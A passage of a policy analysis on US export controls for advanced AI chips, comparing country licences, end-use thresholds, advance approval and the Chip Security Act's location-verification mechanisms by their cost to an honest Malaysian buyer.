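| 10 percent | 300,000 | 380,000 | 63 percent |

The Egyptian bid would have fallen below the lowest row. Exports of a few thousand chips would show that Huawei can deliver and that some government is willing to ignore the American warning. At around 40,000 a year, with repeat orders from the same customers, buyers would be switching to Huawei on a scale that BIS ought to weigh when it tightens a rule. At several hundred thousand a year, the chipmakers' warning would have come true, and Huawei would have to be making far more chips than it planned for 2026 or leaving its Chinese customers short.

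Huawei's sales volume alone would not show that enforcement was the cause, because buyers might choose Huawei for its prices or for financing from Chinese state banks. It would help to know whether those buyers had first tried to buy American chips, and how long they had waited. Comparing countries could also help. If Huawei's sales grew quickly in Malaysia and Thailand but not in the Philippines, which the November rule does not name, licensing would be the likely reason.

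Export figures would also miss rented computing. If a Thai company uses a Huawei CloudMatrix system in China over a network, it has switched to a Chinese supplier, but no chip has crossed a border. A full count would have to include the capacity Huawei rents to customers abroad.

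## Choosing enforcement measures that cost honest buyers less

BIS can act against diversion without making every buyer in Malaysia wait for a licence. One way to compare its options is to divide what each costs honest buyers by the diversion it stops:

Cost per diverted chip stopped = honest chips affected × cost per honest chip ÷ diverted chips stopped

The total burden on honest buyers depends on how long each sale is held up as well as how many sales are affected. A quick check on every chip sold abroad affects far more legitimate trade than a four-month wait in one country, but its total burden may be smaller.

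To compare the measures using one order, suppose the Johor company, which rents only to Malaysian banks and has no Chinese customers, orders 1,000 H100s. The order costs $36 million at the earlier figure of $36,000 per chip, which includes servers and networking. In the 8,000-chip example, a month's delay cost $2.2 million, or $275 per chip, if the operator had not yet paid for the chips. At that rate, a month's delay would cost the Johor company $275,000.

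### Country licences and size thresholds

Under a country licence, Dell cannot ship until BIS approves. The wait would cost the Johor company about $0.8 million if BIS took the 90 days the law allows, and $1.2 million, or about 3 percent of the order's price, if it took 135 days. If the company had already paid for the chips, a 135-day wait would cost it $6.1 million.

A licence requirement can stop a diverted shipment before it leaves. It fails when a front company gets a licence with convincing paperwork, or when smugglers move to a country the rule does not cover.

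BIS could reduce the burden by exempting small orders. The diffusion rule would have let a buyer receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which would have covered this order. Schemes the size of ALX Solutions (about 1,600 chips) and Janford Realtor (400) could also have stayed below that limit, but the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which make up almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion on Epoch AI's list, were far above it. Smugglers could learn to split larger orders among shell companies. Ten such companies could import 17,000 chips a year, so BIS would still need to inspect some small buyers.

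An end-use control with a size threshold puts the burden on operators with Chinese customers. The Johor company has no Chinese customers, so it stays below the threshold and needs no licence. It still has to check who owns the banks, which should take a few days of staff time. If the November 2026 rule had contained only this control, the company could have received its servers without waiting for BIS.

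But this control targets rented computing and does little against smuggling. Customers can also get around it by hiding their ownership or renting from several operators. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s, just under the threshold, from each of ten unconnected operators, and none of the operators would need a licence. Chips spread across ten sites are poorly suited to training one large model but can run finished models well enough.

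### Approving operators in advance

BIS could instead investigate an operator once and then let it buy chips without a licence for each order. The diffusion rule's "validated end user" status would have allowed this for operators that agreed to regular chip counts and inspections.

The operator bears most of the cost, and does so at the start. If approval took 180 days, the Johor company would lose $1.6 million on its first order, compared with $1.2 million under a 135-day licence. It would not have to wait again, so by its second order it would have lost less than under licensing. Delays on three licensed orders would cost it $3.7 million.

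An operator could behave well until it gets advance approval from BIS and then divert chips, so inspectors have to return after approval. BIS may not have the staff for this, since it made only 54 checks before licensing decisions in fiscal 2025 and Malaysia alone has 55 working data-centre projects. Advance approval also favours established companies, because new ones have no record to show. BIS could give a new company provisional approval for a few hundred chips and raise the limit after each clean inspection.

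Approval can also depend on politics. The July 2026 exemption for G42 was in effect an advance approval. The Commerce Department justified it partly by the UAE's help in a war, a basis on which a Malaysian cloud company cannot apply.

### The exemption for American companies

BIS already exempts US-headquartered buyers from the destination requirement, and there is a reasonable case for this. American prosecutors can question a US company's executives, demand its records and seize its assets, which is much harder with a company in Johor. The large American cloud companies also have compliance departments and a lot to lose. American cloud companies account for roughly 28 percent of Malaysian data-centre capacity, so exempting them lets BIS's small staff concentrate on other buyers. The exempt companies are still subject to the end-use control.

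The objection is that the exemption changes who wins customers. Suppose an American cloud company orders the same 1,000 chips for a site in Johor on the same day as the Malaysian one. If the Malaysian company waits 135 days for its licence, the American company can meanwhile collect this much rent, at $3 an hour and 70 percent use:

1,000 × 135 × 24 × 0.7 × $3 = $6.8 million

It can also sign long contracts with the banks the Malaysian company hoped to serve. Companies from allied countries are at the same disadvantage. A Japanese cloud company building in Johor needs a licence, even though the diffusion rule put Japan in its most trusted tier.

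A buyer's nationality is also only a rough guide to the risk. ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor and Supermicro, whose co-founder faces charges, are all American companies. These cases suggest that an American headquarters is not enough to make a buyer trustworthy, though they do not undermine the argument for trusting Microsoft, because none of the three was a large cloud company buying chips for its own data centres. A front company with an office in Florida could try to claim the exemption, and the main protection against this is the report the exporter has to file.

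The exemption may also give local owners a reason to sell their companies to American investors. An operator controlled by an American private equity firm may qualify while a family-owned Malaysian one does not, even if both have the same customers. Because the largest buyers no longer wait for licences in these countries, they also have less reason to press BIS for quick decisions, though Microsoft's lobbying against the diffusion rule's limits suggests they might do so anyway.

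BIS could keep most of the benefit and reduce the unfairness by exempting any company that has a clean record, discloses its owners and accepts inspections. Microsoft would qualify easily. The Johor company could also qualify, but only after BIS had inspected it, so the exemption would depend on the same scarce staff as advance approval.

### The Chip Security Act

Location verification lets officials check after delivery whether chips are still where they were sent, while licences require them to judge a buyer before it has the chips. The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for AI chips sent to any foreign country. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with several cosponsors, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

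Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as originally written, gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It also ordered a study of more intrusive methods, such as verifying what work a chip was doing and changing how illegally acquired chips function.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to the indictment a week earlier. It reports a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a 42 to 0 vote. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the administration, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security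 Act* (2026).

In June Huizenga offered the bill again, with further changes, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares that amendment (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) with the original bill and with the March provisions that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
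| Deadline for basic checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What Commerce must require | Location verification | A mechanism that can show diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS of failed checks or tampering | Required | Required | Optional |
| Deadline for studying stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
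| Stronger mechanisms, up to two years after the study | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The June text would accept several kinds of mechanism:

- Inspectors audit or count the chips at the buyer's site from time to time.
- A US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary judges reliable, periodically attests that all the chips are accounted for.
- A trusted server exchanges timed signals, or pings, with the chip.
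- The Secretary can approve other methods that show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The Secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Attestation again favours American companies, because a company must keep continuous control of the chips it vouches for. Dell could not keep control of the chips after delivering them to the Johor company, so the Johor company would have to persuade the Secretary that it was itself reliable.

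Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the audits are only "periodic" and argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating items first. This is a good point. Operators reportedly emptied one data centre after Nvidia's only inspection, and surprise visits would put little burden on honest operators.

The Chip Security Act's chances depend on the defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (E&E News, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*), but the Senate's version had stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). By November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee,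 signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

If the president signed the June text into law on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by 18 July 2027, propose a rule by 16 September and require the basic checks by 20 December 2027. By then, honest buyers in Malaysia would have needed licences for 13 months. The stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

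It is also unclear whether location checks would replace licences or add to them. The 2025 text included the hope that the checks would lead to more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partners. The June text calls only for "any recommendations" from Commerce on such flexibility. If BIS kept the licence requirement for Malaysia and added location checks, the Johor company would pay for both.

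### Whether chipmakers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark.

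Foster is a cosponsor with an interest in making the bill look practical, but he is also a physicist and unlikely to have misunderstood the discussion. Both statements could be sincere, since Nvidia may be able to locate its own chips even if the association doubts that every chip company can do so within a year.

However, the association's objection does not fit the bill well. Audits are neither new nor untested, since Nvidia has already counted the chips at Megaspeed's sites. The bill also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. If pings did not work by then, Commerce could require audits.

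Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is further evidence that location checks are possible. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A smuggler would presumably not turn it on, so a voluntary tool is no substitute for a requirement.

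The ping method uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another device cannot answer in its place. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small computer in Johor to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, but would have to do this for every chip.

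### What location checks would cost

The bill's texts order Commerce to analyse the costs but give no price per chip. Assuming the $20,000 site visit used earlier, two audit visits a year to a site with 1,000 chips would cost $40 per chip, or $200 over five years. The chips would fill 125 servers, which inspectors could count in a day or two. For a buyer with 50 chips, the same visits would cost $800 per chip a year. Small buyers would therefore probably be better off with pings, which need little more than a software update and a server that many buyers can share.

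These figures allow a rough comparison with licences. Suppose a country receives 100,000 chips a year, of which 10,000 are bound for diversion, 25,000 go to American companies and 65,000 go to other honest buyers.

| Measure | Honest chips affected | Cost per honest chip | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country licence, 135-day wait, American companies exempt | 65,000 | $1,220 | $79 million |
| Two audits a year for five years, all buyers | 90,000 | $200 | $18 million |

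Audits affect more of honest buyers' chips than licences do, but cost less than a quarter as much. They would therefore cost less per diverted chip stopped if they stopped at least 23 percent as many diverted chips as licences. Nobody has measured how many either would stop, and audits would compare less favourably in a country with many small sites.

Audits and pings detect missing chips only after the fact, but they can expose a bad customer before its next order. This matters most in long-running schemes. Megaspeed bought chips for more than two years, and regular counts might have shown much sooner that some were missing. In the Supermicro case, servers allegedly reached China within two months, so an audit every six months could have come too late, while pings could have detected the move within days. Neither method addresses remote access.

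### Security objections and false alarms

Software that reports a chip's location to an outside server gives hackers another target, and foreign spies would want a central record of where every exported chip is. Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that building back doors and kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Some buyers, such as banks and government agencies, keep their machines off outside networks, so they would need audits instead.

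The June text addresses some of these worries. It does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, hardware changes or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity, though it doesn't clearly forbid Commerce from requiring them. It also directs Commerce to work out how the checks would apply in countries with strict data privacy laws.

False alarms are likely to be the more common problem for honest buyers. Network faults can make a nearby chip look distant or stop it from responding. If each chip responded correctly on 99.9 percent of days, a data centre with 1,000 chips would still average one failure a day, and an operator that had to report every failure would file about 365 reports a year. Allowing a week for repeat tests would remove nearly all of these reports. A week would not be enough if a cut cable disconnected all 1,000 chips for ten days, which would look exactly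 like a theft. An inspector or a video call could confirm that the chips were still there.

The June text would allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before any report to BIS, but leaves the final rule to define how long that is. The consequences of a failed check matter even more than the time allowed. If a failure leads only to a question from BIS, an honest operator loses an afternoon. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced chips and verify each licence before a chip could connect. If a fault in that system shut down the Johor company's 1,000 chips, the company would lose about $50,000 in rent a day.

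### Comparing the measures

The table shows how each measure would affect the Johor company's order if that measure were the only one in force. The costs for licences and approval assume the company has not yet paid for its chips.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | Added wait for the order | Cost to the Johor company | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country licence | Every buyer in the country | 90 to 135 days | $0.8 million to $1.2 million | Smugglers use another country or get a licence with false papers |
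| Country licence with American companies exempt | Local and allied buyers | 90 to 135 days | The same, plus customers lost to American rivals | A front company claims an American headquarters |
| End-use control with a threshold | Operators with Chinese customers | None | A few days of staff time | Customers hide their owners or rent from several operators |
| Advance approval | Operators that apply | 180 days once, then none | $1.6 million once | An approved operator later diverts chips |
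| Location verification by audit | Foreign buyers of all kinds | None | $40,000 a year | Inspectors find out after the chips have gone |

No single measure deals with both smuggling and rented computing. Combining location checks with a threshold on Chinese customers would address both and burden the Johor company much less than a country licence. BIS could then require licences only for very large orders and for buyers that refuse inspection. This combination would let through some first shipments that a licence might have stopped, so someone who thinks a single large diversion would be disastrous has reason to prefer licences despite the greater burden.

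If BIS keeps country licences, faster decisions would help honest buyers most. A 30-day wait would cost the Johor company about $0.3 million instead of $1.2 million. Approving applications automatically whenever BIS missed its 90-day limit would be risky, because smugglers could also benefit from the backlog. Congress could instead require BIS, after 60 days, to either state a specific concern or allow delivery to a site that has passed an inspection and accepts location checks.

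Clearer thresholds would cost the government almost nothing. BIS could say whether the 12 million TPP limit applies to each Chinese-headquartered customer or to all of them together. It could also publish a list of sufficient checks, as it did for foundries. A seller who had completed those checks would have less reason to refuse an honest buyer's order out of caution.

Shared records would improve both inspections and licensing. The June text would let Commerce record the location and end user of every exported chip, and Rehman argues that this should be compulsory. The text does not provide for sharing these records with foreign governments, though Malaysia has asked Washington for such a list. If BIS gave Malaysian officials the entries for their own country, they could check a site in Johor, which they can visit far more easily than an American officer can. Buyers would lose some commercial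 privacy but would not wait longer for their chips.

Honest buyers also need a way to correct mistakes, including mistaken refusals by sellers, which they cannot appeal to BIS. BIS could let a refused buyer request a site visit at its own expense and share the result with any seller the buyer names. In the earlier example, a $100 million order was worth $20 million to the Johor company, so at the same rate a $36 million order would be worth about $7 million. A $20,000 visit would be worth paying for even if only one visit in a hundred reversed a refusal.
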